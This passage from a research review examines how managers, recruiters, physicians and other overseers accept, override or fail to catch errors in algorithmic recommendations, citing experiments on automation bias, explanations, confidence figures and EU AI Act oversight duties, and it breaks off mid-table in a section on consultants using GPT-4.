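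In some conditions, the AI made the best possible predictions for the easy crop but systematic errors for the hard one. People then left fewer of the easy predictions to it, even though its errors on the hard crop did not affect its predictions for the easy one. When the AI erred on the easy crop, people did not leave fewer of the hard predictions to it and, if anything, left more.

A model's mistakes in one area often tell a manager something about its reliability in another. If the software orders too many winter coats because the stock records are wrong, she has good reason to check its orders for scarves. If it ordered too many because the coats were a new style, she has no such reason to doubt its orders for plain white socks. A manager who knows only that the software failed can't tell which of these happened, so she may distrust too many or too few of its recommendations.

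### Experienced staff who rejected good advice

Few of these experiments observed people doing their own jobs, and field experiments are still a minority in this research. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, covers 39 papers, of which 8 include field experiments and 14 used paid experiments of other kinds.

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (2022), Allen and Choudhury studied corporate IT support staff, who were not managers but were dealing with problems from their own field. Each worker handled some requests with a tool that listed the most likely solutions and others without it. The researchers compared the share of requests that workers resolved each way.

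Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. Usage records showed that the least and most experienced workers both tended to ignore its correct advice, apparently for different reasons. The newer workers couldn't tell whether a suggestion was good. The most experienced workers were the best able to add to the tool's suggestions, but they trusted their own knowledge of the company's systems more than the tool. They also felt more responsible for any damage if they accepted its advice.

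That sense of responsibility may make an override sensible for the worker even when it is bad for the firm. An expert who applies the tool's solution and takes down a server will have to explain herself, while one who ignores a good suggestion may lose only an hour. If she expects more blame for following wrong advice than for rejecting correct advice, she will be willing to reject a lot of correct advice.

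This result helps explain why experience is a poor guide to who should be allowed to override the tool. Experience can make a person better at spotting errors but also too ready to see them. Training might help newer workers, but the most experienced ones may need assurance that they won't be blamed for following the tool. The evidence for these motives comes largely from interviews and follow-up analyses, so it is weaker than the evidence that moderately experienced staff gained most.

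### Managers who disliked the answer

The clearest evidence that managers' feelings affect their overrides comes from an experiment on performance reviews. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes the experiment, in which Lin, Cheng and Humphreys had 242 experienced managers each evaluate an invented employee. The managers could use an algorithm's rating of the employee's customer relationships, which the researchers randomly set to high or low.

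About 60% of the managers used a high rating from the algorithm, but only about 42% used a low one. Managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, and did not seem to have concluded that the algorithm was flawed. Some extra suspicion of low ratings might be reasonable, since most employees in real firms receive high ones. But the link between worry and avoidance suggests that many managers were avoiding an awkward conversation.

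Selective use of this kind can look like error correction. Suppose an algorithm produces 100 high ratings and 100 low ones, and 10 of each are wrong. Managers who reject 40% of the high ratings and 58% of the low ones, without regard to accuracy, will reject about 6 of the 10 unfairly low ratings but only 4 of the 10 overly generous ones. They will also reject about 52 of the 90 correct low ratings. Employees would remember the unfair ratings that a manager corrected, and few people would complain about the generous ones she accepted.

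Letting managers adjust the final rating did not make them more willing to use a low one, although small adjustments had worked well in the forecasting experiments, where forecasters changed students' percentiles and didn't have to face the students afterwards. Managers were more willing when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback. With that option, 63% used the low rating, apparently because they felt they understood how the algorithm had reached it.

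The higher figure shows that managers became more willing to accept bad news from the algorithm. Because the employee was invented, the managers had no knowledge of their own to check the rating against, so the experiment could not test whether they would reject an unfair one. A manager who can change the weights might correct a rating that overlooks an important part of the job, or might choose weights that give the answer she wanted.

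## Whether people keep checking a model that is usually right

A manager who trusts a model may accept its recommendations without looking at them closely, because they have nearly always been right. If she does this when she has evidence against them, it is called automation bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. Suppose a bank uses software to detect fraud. An analyst makes an omission error if she lets a strange payment through because no alarm sounded. She makes a commission error if she blocks a customer's card because the software flagged a hotel bill, even though the file shows that the customer booked the hotel a month ago. Omission errors are probably harder to avoid, because nothing prompts the analyst to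 look.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of the difference may be due to correct suggestions improving accuracy rather than wrong ones reducing it.

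High adherence limits how many errors people can correct, though it doesn't by itself prove automation bias. Prison staff in Catalonia confirm or change the assessments of RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether inmates will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time. They can therefore have corrected at most 3.2% of all its assessments, however many were wrong.

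### Why a better model can leave more errors

Checking takes effort, and it catches errors less often as the model improves. Suppose a store manager spends a few minutes, worth €1, checking each order. A wrong order costs €20, and a check catches 60% of wrong orders without spoiling any right ones. If 10% of orders are wrong, a check saves €1.20 on average, which is more than it costs. If a better model gets only 5% wrong, a check saves €0.60, so a sensible manager stops checking. She then misses all 5 errors in every 100 orders, whereas she missed 4 with the old model.

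The better model still costs less here, at €100 per 100 orders. The old one cost €180, made up of €100 for checking and €80 for the remaining errors. A firm that looked only at errors would miss the saving in the manager's time. The risk that she stops checking while it is still worthwhile is greater when she bears the cost of checking and the firm pays for the errors.

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, puts the argument into a formal model of hiring. An AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and its precision is *a*. If half of the candidates are good, the odds that a given candidate is good are

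(*s*/(1 − *s*))^(*a* − 1)

The score gives no information at *a* = 1, and the odds move further from even as *a* rises. The recruiter can follow the score or check, which lowers her payoff by *C* but always reveals the right answer, worth 1. She checks only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. The table shows the results for *C* = 0.1, where she doesn't check if one answer is at least 90% likely.

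| Precision *a* | AI alone is right | Candidates she checks | Recruiter and AI are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 20% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

As the AI becomes more accurate, joint accuracy falls at first and then recovers because a very good AI needs little checking. The fall is small in this example, but it grows if checking takes more effort.

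In the same model, a recruiter who underrates the AI makes better decisions, because she checks more. That result depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the right answer. If her own judgement is often wrong, more checking can lead her to make harmful overrides more often, and the case for a weaker AI is much less clear.

### Recruiters with better and worse models

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 freelance recruiters, who each screened 44 résumés for a software job that required mathematical ability. The résumés came from data on people who had taken an international skills test, so each decision had a known right answer.

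The recruiters were randomly assigned to receive either no recommendations or recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The instructions stated how accurate the recommendations were. After 12 practice résumés with feedback, the recruiters judged 32 without it. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, on top of hourly pay that averaged about $40. The table gives the adjusted results for the 32 résumés, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

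| Recommendations | Share followed | Seconds per résumé | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect models spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the better one, although they didn't open significantly more of the information. The difference in accuracy is much less certain than the difference in time. It is one percentage point, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the weaker model's users scored 7.4 and the better model's users 7.2, a gap that chance would produce about 5% of the time.

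Recruiters using the 85% accurate model were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Inattention therefore can't be the main reason they did worse than the model. They overrode too many good recommendations. A firm would have done better to let that model decide alone than to pair recruiters with either imperfect model.

Based on a rough estimate from the published averages, the recruiters overrode about 52% of the 85% model's wrong recommendations and 22% of its right ones. With the 75% model, they overrode about 95% and 31%. The 95% figure is hard to believe because the recruiters judged only 72% of résumés correctly on their own, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size. The difference fits the effort argument, but the weaker model's mistakes may also have been easier to spot.

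The result seemed to come mainly from recruiters who said they had considerable experience. The weaker model raised their accuracy by about 3 points, compared with less than half a point for the others. But the almost perfect model raised it by only 11 points, compared with 17 for the others, because the experienced recruiters were less willing to follow it. These differences come from separate estimates for each group and are small enough to be due to chance, though the most experienced IT support staff also ignored good advice.

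### Leaving the worst recommendations alone

People who check a model's recommendations may still look for errors in the wrong places. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly Swiss university students, to predict American pupils' percentiles on a maths test. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and equally accurate ones from another person. Some had to accept the recommendations, while 184 could change them as much as they liked.

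Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change its recommendations. Letting them make changes raised that share by 7 percentage points, but their changes made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did change one with a large error, they tended to change it by less.

Participants had little information with which to detect the errors, so this may not be a failure of attention. They saw only a short profile of each pupil and never learned the results. If a pupil with an average profile has an exceptional score, the model's recommendation will be far off but still look sensible. In a summary on an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova say that a human monitor's value probably depends on the monitor's expertise and access to the underlying information, among other things.

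In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers whether an AI had read the right greenhouse-gas figure from a table in a company report. The workers could check every answer, and the researchers controlled the errors by writing the AI's suggestions themselves. Each worker saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong.

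People's knowledge strongly affected how many wrong suggestions they caught. They caught 82% of those with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to understand the reporting rules to see the mistake. Motivation seemed to matter less, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. People spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones.

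The first three suggestions did not change how people treated the rest. This is some evidence against the idea that a few good answers make people too trusting of a system, but seeing three suggestions is very different from using a system that recommends good orders for a year.

Workers who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Suspicion was bound to help when four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If only one in twenty had been wrong, the same attitude could have lowered accuracy, so sceptics may not be the best reviewers for a firm with a good model.

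### Doctors and a failing system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when a good system deteriorates. In the study, 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. It was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In those last ten cases, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which was another sign of failure.

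The physicians were right 81% of the time in the first ten cases and 58% in the last ten. In the first ten, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. After that, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who had not yet seen its recommendation.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' 58% accuracy there is also the share of wrong recommendations they caught. Yet only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. As with the child-abuse hotline, people can correct individual cases without realising that the system has a fault.

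Half of the physicians had to give their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. This didn't improve accuracy overall, though the researchers had expected it to help. In the last block, these physicians' final diagnoses were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial diagnoses were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so they must have changed some right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in those initial diagnoses also fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest tentatively that the physicians wrongly began to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

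Reliability fell far faster than it usually would in practice, and always in the same order, so tiredness or the mismatched pictures could explain part of the result. The physicians also lacked the other facts they would normally have about a patient. Managers who soon see how their decisions turn out would get a clearer warning.

### Workload, approval and blame

How carefully managers check a recommendation depends partly on how much work and risk their firm attaches to overriding it. Confirming a default order is easier than changing it, so a manager who gains nothing from a better order has a reason to confirm the default even when she doubts it.

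In a study by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest could simply reject it. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

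Requiring approval for overrides probably has a similar effect. It may help where managers override too many good recommendations, as the car-parts managers did, and do harm where they already accept too many bad ones. There is little direct evidence on approval rules. An approver who knows less about the case than the manager might also reject her best overrides.

Blame affects how sure a manager must be that a recommendation is wrong before she overrides it. Suppose she faces a yes-or-no recommendation and cares only about avoiding blame. If a failed override brings her *b* times as much blame as accepting a wrong recommendation, she will override only when the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds *b*/(1 + *b*). With equal blame, she needs to be more than 50% sure. If a failed override brings four times the blame, she needs to be more than 80% sure, and she will let through many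 errors she suspects. The experienced IT staff had the opposite incentive, because they expected to answer for damage caused by the tool's advice.

Many managers may not know which kind of blame to expect. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a 2026 Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter would blame the employee who used the AI for a serious mistake, another quarter the employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% would blame the supplier, and about as many were unsure. The survey collected opinions about AI systems' mistakes, so it doesn't show whom firms actually punish or what happens to a manager whose override fails.

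HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment with managers that links responsibility more closely to checking. The researchers told some managers that a piece of work came from an AI tool, others that it came from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and others that it came from a human employee called Alex. The label made little difference to most managers. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, calling the AI an employee reduced the detection of errors by about 16%.

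These managers also accepted less responsibility. Gaetano reports in *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* that the share of accountability they assigned to the manager fell by about 9 percentage points, while the share they assigned to the AI rose by about 8. This is consistent with people checking less when they feel less responsible, but it doesn't prove that the shift caused the missed errors. The result also comes from one subgroup, whose organisations may be unusual in other ways.

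### Losing the skill to check

Even a manager with good incentives may lose the ability to judge a recommendation if she stops making decisions herself. The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors who used AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors found growths in about 28% of examinations before the AI was introduced. Three months afterward, they found growths in about 22% of the examinations they did without it.

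The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use the AI. The doctors also performed about twice as many colonoscopies after its introduction, so they may have had less time for each. A later Norwegian study found no significant change. Life.hu's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026) reports that the Norwegian study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but researchers haven't established it even for doctors, and a planner's work differs a good deal from searching for growths on a screen.

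Airlines give pilots special training to guard against relying too much on the autopilot. A retailer could similarly have its buyers plan a few orders each week without the software.

### What Article 14 expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the law classes as high-risk. These include software for recruiting, promoting or dismissing staff and for assessing people's credit, but not most ordering or pricing software. Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can interpret and override the output, understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

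These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could give them everything the law requires and they could still miss most errors. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) point out that human oversight has become prominent in regulation although little is known about how it works in real conditions. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: people using AI could be required to do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their physicians failed the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% model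 met the second standard but fell well short of the first.

The evidence supports giving overseers the power to intervene, because the physicians rejected many wrong recommendations and the Allegheny hotline staff investigated many families whose scores were too low. It gives much less reason to expect one overseer to notice that a system is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers should share responsibility for noticing this, because they can monitor many cases at once.

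An organisation could start by counting overrides. The physicians' accuracy implies that they overrode between 9% and 29% of recommendations in the first block and 58% in the last. A count would have shown overrides at least doubling, even though most of the physicians reported no change in the AI.

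## Whether explanations, confidence figures and checking procedures help

Organisations may be able to detect a failing model by counting overrides, but the count doesn't help a manager decide whether to accept a particular recommendation. Software designers try to help with that decision by explaining how the model works or displaying a confidence figure. Firms also change the procedure, for example by asking managers for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation.

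A remedy can change how often a manager overrides recommendations without helping her choose which ones to override. If an explanation leads the manager who left 220 errors in the earlier example to drop half of her overrides at random, the total falls to 160, but she is no better at identifying wrong recommendations. To help her tell wrong recommendations from right ones, a remedy has to affect her response to the two differently.

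### Showing how the model works

A manager who can see how a model reaches its answer might notice when its method doesn't suit a case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model's predictions.

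In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The simplest version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It worked well for ordinary flats but ignored whether a flat had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers therefore included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, surely more than most buyers would pay.

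People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who saw only the number, even though they had the best chance of noticing the problem. General trust in the model doesn't seem to explain this, because on ordinary flats, people who saw the two-fact formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of an eight-fact version. Seeing the formula apparently made them worse at telling a bad prediction from a good one. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and used prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

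The first two experiments also included a real flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, so estimates could be checked against a correct price, which an invented flat doesn't have. People who saw the formula estimated the real flat's price less accurately than people who saw only the prediction. Those who had no model were more accurate than those who had one.

The formula may have given people so many numbers to read that they overlooked the odd layout. The fourth experiment tested this by warning some of its 800 participants that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the prediction less than those who didn't, as before. People who got the warning made larger corrections, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

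Warning people about unusual inputs is more promising than showing them the model's formula, but the evidence for it comes from only two flats, both of which the model had priced far too high. Software can flag an unusual input whether or not its recommendation is wrong. A shop that has never ordered 300 trays may need that many for a street festival. A warning might lead people to change a correct recommendation to order 300, and the experiment doesn't show how often they would.

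The formula did help the researchers, who used it to work out which flats the model would misprice. An analyst could study a firm's ordering software in the same way and tell managers which cases to watch for. This work takes time and is a different task from judging one recommendation after another.

### Showing which facts the model uses

A manager may not need to know the algorithm's formula if she can find out whether it already accounts for the fact she has in mind. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested this narrower kind of explanation in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They suspected that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting.

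Suppose the software forecasts demand for 100 trays on both Tuesday and Friday. The manager tends to overestimate ordinary demand by 20, so her own forecast for Tuesday is 120. A school has ordered 40 meals by telephone for Friday, so her forecast for Friday is 160. If she settles halfway between her forecast and the software's each time, she will choose 110 and 130. Demand turns out to be 100 on Tuesday and 140 on Friday. She was 10 too high on Tuesday, when she should have followed the software, and 10 too low on Friday, when she followed it too closely.

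No single weight is right for both days. Let *w* be the weight she gives her own forecast, *e* her error about ordinary demand and *s* the effect of what only she knows. If the software is right about everything else, her final forecast is too high by

*w* × *e* − (1 − *w*) × *s*

The best weight is zero on Tuesday, because *s* is zero, and two thirds on Friday, when *s* is 40. Instead of averaging, she would do better to start from the software's 100 each day and add the school's 40 meals on Friday.

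Balakrishnan and her co-authors asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which raised their own prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they weren't shown how it combined them. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it didn't have cut their error by 34%.

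These results are good evidence that people got better at telling when to follow the algorithm. They had followed it too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't, so a general rise or fall in trust would have helped with one problem and worsened the other. But the researchers presumably gave participants their private information in a tidy form. A store manager has to remember the telephone call, judge how many trays it is worth and find out whether someone has already entered the order.

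Knowing the model's inputs can also prevent double counting, as in the bank-holiday example. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses when AI advice helps or harms people who combine it imperfectly with what they know. One such imperfection is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose last week's strong sales put the odds of high demand at 3 to 1, or 75%. If the software proposes a large order because of the same sales, the manager learns nothing new from the proposal. If she treats it as separate evidence of equal strength, she will put the odds at 9 to 1, or 90%, and will probably see no reason to check the order.

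Another option is to let the software combine the person's judgment with its own forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking a person only how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use. The usual alternative is to feed her full forecast into the algorithm. In the tray example, a full forecast of 160 mixes the school's 40 meals with the manager's own error of 20, and the software can't separate them. If the firm asks only for the adjustment, she will say 40.

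The paper proves, for simplified models, that asking for the adjustment rather than the full forecast gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. The gain depends on the size of that error. Suppose facts known only to the manager typically move demand by 20 trays, and her estimate of ordinary demand is also typically off by 20, at random. If she gives the software her full forecast, it does best by moving its own prediction halfway towards hers, which leaves a typical error of about 14 trays. If she gives it only an adjustment, and her adjustments are typically off by 5, the error is about 5.

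Adjustments can contain systematic as well as random error. When the manufacturers' planners studied by Fildes and Goodwin raised a forecast, they often raised it too much. A firm that collects adjustments would need to compare them with results and scale down the kinds that are regularly too large.

### Showing how confident the model is

Confidence figures should help managers decide which recommendations to check. They are calibrated if they match the model's actual accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the recommendations given with 70% confidence are right.

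Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, with 95% confidence in 800 of them and 70% in the other 200. If the figures are calibrated, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second are wrong. The manager who catches 60% of wrong recommendations and overrides 20% of right ones could review only the second group. If her two rates stay the same there, she will correct 36 errors and add 28, leaving 92 errors across all 1,000 recommendations, compared with 100 if she accepts everything and 220 if she reviews everything.

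The confidence figure has only shifted her overrides to cases where they are more likely to be right. She is no better at judging any one recommendation than before, and the figure can't help her with the 40 wrong recommendations to which the software gives high confidence.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) starts from the idea that people often can't use calibrated confidence accurately, so a correct figure may not lead to the best decision. The researchers used data from thousands of interactions to model how people take or ignore advice, then adjusted the AI's reported confidence to suit those habits. If people treated 80% as though it were 65%, for example, the software might display 92%. The adjustment never gives a lower figure to a case with higher real confidence.

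A firm that did this would be showing its managers numbers it knew were wrong. A manager who kept records would find that recommendations marked 92% were right only 80% of the time, and might reasonably stop believing the numbers. The correction would also go out of date as she learned to use the figures differently.

The larger problem may be that people overestimate their own knowledge, which a more accurate figure for the AI's confidence doesn't correct. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in a fact-checking study that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underrated the AI.

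Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people, and showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. The result may apply less well to managers who have private information, because the AI's confidence doesn't reflect it.

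### The score an admissions officer happened to see

Even a calibrated score may not show that an equally good model would have given a different one. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied this at a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in one admissions round. They built two models the same way, but trained one on a single year of past applicants and the other on two. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10 by their chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores.

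For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers saw one number, with nothing to show how uncertain it was or that another model had given a different score. The experiment therefore measures how much an arbitrary difference in scores affects decisions. It doesn't test whether showing uncertainty helps people.

Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 21% of the time. The effect also didn't grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But the margin of error includes an increase of about one percentage point, a quarter of these applicants' admission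 rate, so a moderate effect remains possible.

The result can't show whether officers recognised bad scores. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, and the models predicted only what the university had decided in the past. An officer who ignored every score would produce the same result as one who relied on scores but knew that small differences meant little. The university also presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, so officers had less reason to follow them than a manager has for confirming a default order.

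The experiment still gives reason to be cautious about scores that look precise, because one extra year of training data changed the scores of nearly three in four applicants. Telling managers when two equally good models disagree might draw attention to doubtful cases, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Showing facts instead of a verdict

A designer can also leave out the recommendation and show the manager the facts that matter most in each case. The manager then has no wrong recommendation to accept, and she can check a fact such as the stock count for herself. Guo and Spiess (2026) analyse this arrangement mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, the algorithm has every recorded fact about a case but can show only a few, and the person estimates the rest from what is usual.

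The effect of an explanation depends on whether the user considers why the algorithm chose the facts it presents. A naive user takes those facts at face value, while a sophisticated user knows the rule for choosing them and also learns from the choice. For example, if software highlights whatever is most unusual in a CV and doesn't mention the applicant's work history, a sophisticated recruiter will infer that the history is fairly ordinary.

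One of Guo and Spiess's examples shows how a rule that works for one kind of user can fail for the other. In a version adapted to a store, a promotion adds 40 trays to demand and good weather adds one. Each has an independent 50% chance of happening, and the algorithm can show only one of the two facts. If exactly one of them happens, it shows whether the weather is good. Otherwise, it shows whether there is a promotion.

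A sophisticated manager knows there is no promotion when she sees good weather and that there is one when she sees bad weather, so she can always work out demand exactly. A naive manager who sees the weather learns nothing about the promotion, so she allows for 20 extra trays and is wrong by 20. This happens half the time. If the algorithm always showed the promotion, she would never be wrong by more than half a tray.

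When choosing a rule for which facts the algorithm shows, it is safer to design for naive users. A sophisticated user may miss information that a rule designed for her would give, but in theory she does at least as well as a naive user would with the same rule. The best rule for naive users is also practical to compute when the algorithm shows only a few facts. Finding the best rule for sophisticated users is NP-hard, which means no known method works efficiently in every case.

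Showing more facts can make a naive user's beliefs less accurate, even if every fact is true. Suppose a delivery is equally likely to be late, incomplete or neither, but is never both late and incomplete. Today's delivery has neither problem. With no information, the manager gives each problem a one-in-three chance. If the algorithm tells her only that the delivery is on time, she raises the chance that it is incomplete to one in two. This makes her beliefs slightly less accurate, raising their total squared error from 0.22 to 0.25.

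Guo and Spiess used survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis to simulate naive users. They measured the users' errors about each home's value and other characteristics, scaled so that the error is 1 when users see no facts.

| Facts shown about each home | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten for every home | 0.39 |
| All 43 | 0.24 |
| Ten chosen separately for each home | 0.16 |
| As many as helped for each home (typically 25) | 0.13 |

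The gain from choosing facts separately is probably exaggerated. The simulated algorithm had each home's value when it chose which facts to show, so it could pick the ones that would lead the user towards the right answer. Ordering software can't do this because it doesn't have next week's sales figures. The simulated users also combined the facts by an exact formula, but real people weigh facts inconsistently, and a manager who gets a list of facts instead of a recommendation has to do that weighing.

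Private information is also harder to allow for when users are naive. Guo and Spiess prove that private information can't raise a sophisticated user's average error, whatever rule the algorithm follows. Their proof doesn't cover naive users, so a firm can't assume that a rule that works for naive managers without private information will be safe for those who have it.

### Judging first and giving a reason

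A manager who judges a case before seeing the recommendation has to look at the case herself, so she may notice something odd that the recommendation would have led her to overlook. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people estimated the price of every flat before they learned that they would have a model's help. Seeing the model's formula no longer made them worse at correcting its bad predictions.

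That is weak evidence for judging first, because everyone in the experiment did it. They can only be compared with people in the earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways, such as giving people ten practice flats instead of three. The experiment with physicians assigned the order at random, and judging first didn't help overall.

Judging before seeing the advice may also make people too attached to their own answer. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people mostly kept their first answer, even when the advice was right. A firm that asks managers to judge first could therefore get more overrides of both correct and incorrect recommendations.

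Requiring a written reason probably reduces overrides, because it makes overriding more trouble. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, and a manager corrects 60 of them but also overrides 180 correct recommendations. If she drops a third of each kind of override to avoid the paperwork, total errors fall from 220 to 180, but she catches only 40 of the model's mistakes. Amazon's managers reportedly became reluctant to override once they had to justify it, but this doesn't show that their remaining overrides were better.

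A more specific question might better separate corrective overrides from harmful ones. If the form requires the manager to name a fact the software lacks, she may be able to do so for 45 of her 60 corrective overrides but only 20 of her 180 harmful ones. If the firm allows only those 65, the total falls to 75 errors, fewer than the 100 the model would make alone. These numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how managers would answer. Some would learn to write whatever gets an override approved, so the firm would have to check whether the facts were real and whether the software already used them.

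The form would apply the approach that worked in the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which are the best evidence here that a remedy can help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Warnings about unusual cases also made people correct bad predictions more, but they could raise false alarms. Confidence figures can help a manager choose which cases to review, but they don't make her a better judge of those cases. Having her make her own judgment before she sees the recommendation, or asking her for a reason in general terms, may only change how often she overrides. Laypeople pricing flats got worse at telling good predictions from bad ones when they were shown the formula.

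## Whether managers can find errors in advice from language models

Language models, including those behind ChatGPT, generate text from patterns in huge amounts of writing, so a manager can ask one almost anything, such as whether to open her shop on Sundays. She can get a recommendation and a page of reasons for it in the same reply.

Ordering software makes the same kind of forecast thousands of times, so a firm can count how often it is wrong. A manager who asks a language model whether to open on Sundays has no comparable record of earlier answers. Without an error rate, she can't work out how many false alarms to accept. The answer may also change if she words the question differently. A mistaken order for 2,000 trays looks wrong at once, but a fluent page of reasons looks much the same whether its conclusion is right or wrong. If she objects, the model can generate more reasons.

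### Consultants and a misleading case

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 373 received a case about an invented company whose chief executive wanted to know which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They were given a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

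The researchers pretested the case several times to make sure GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would get it wrong even with the interviews. They then randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. Good work could affect the consultants' bonuses, and nobody had to follow the model's advice.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the advice, out of 10 |
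|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
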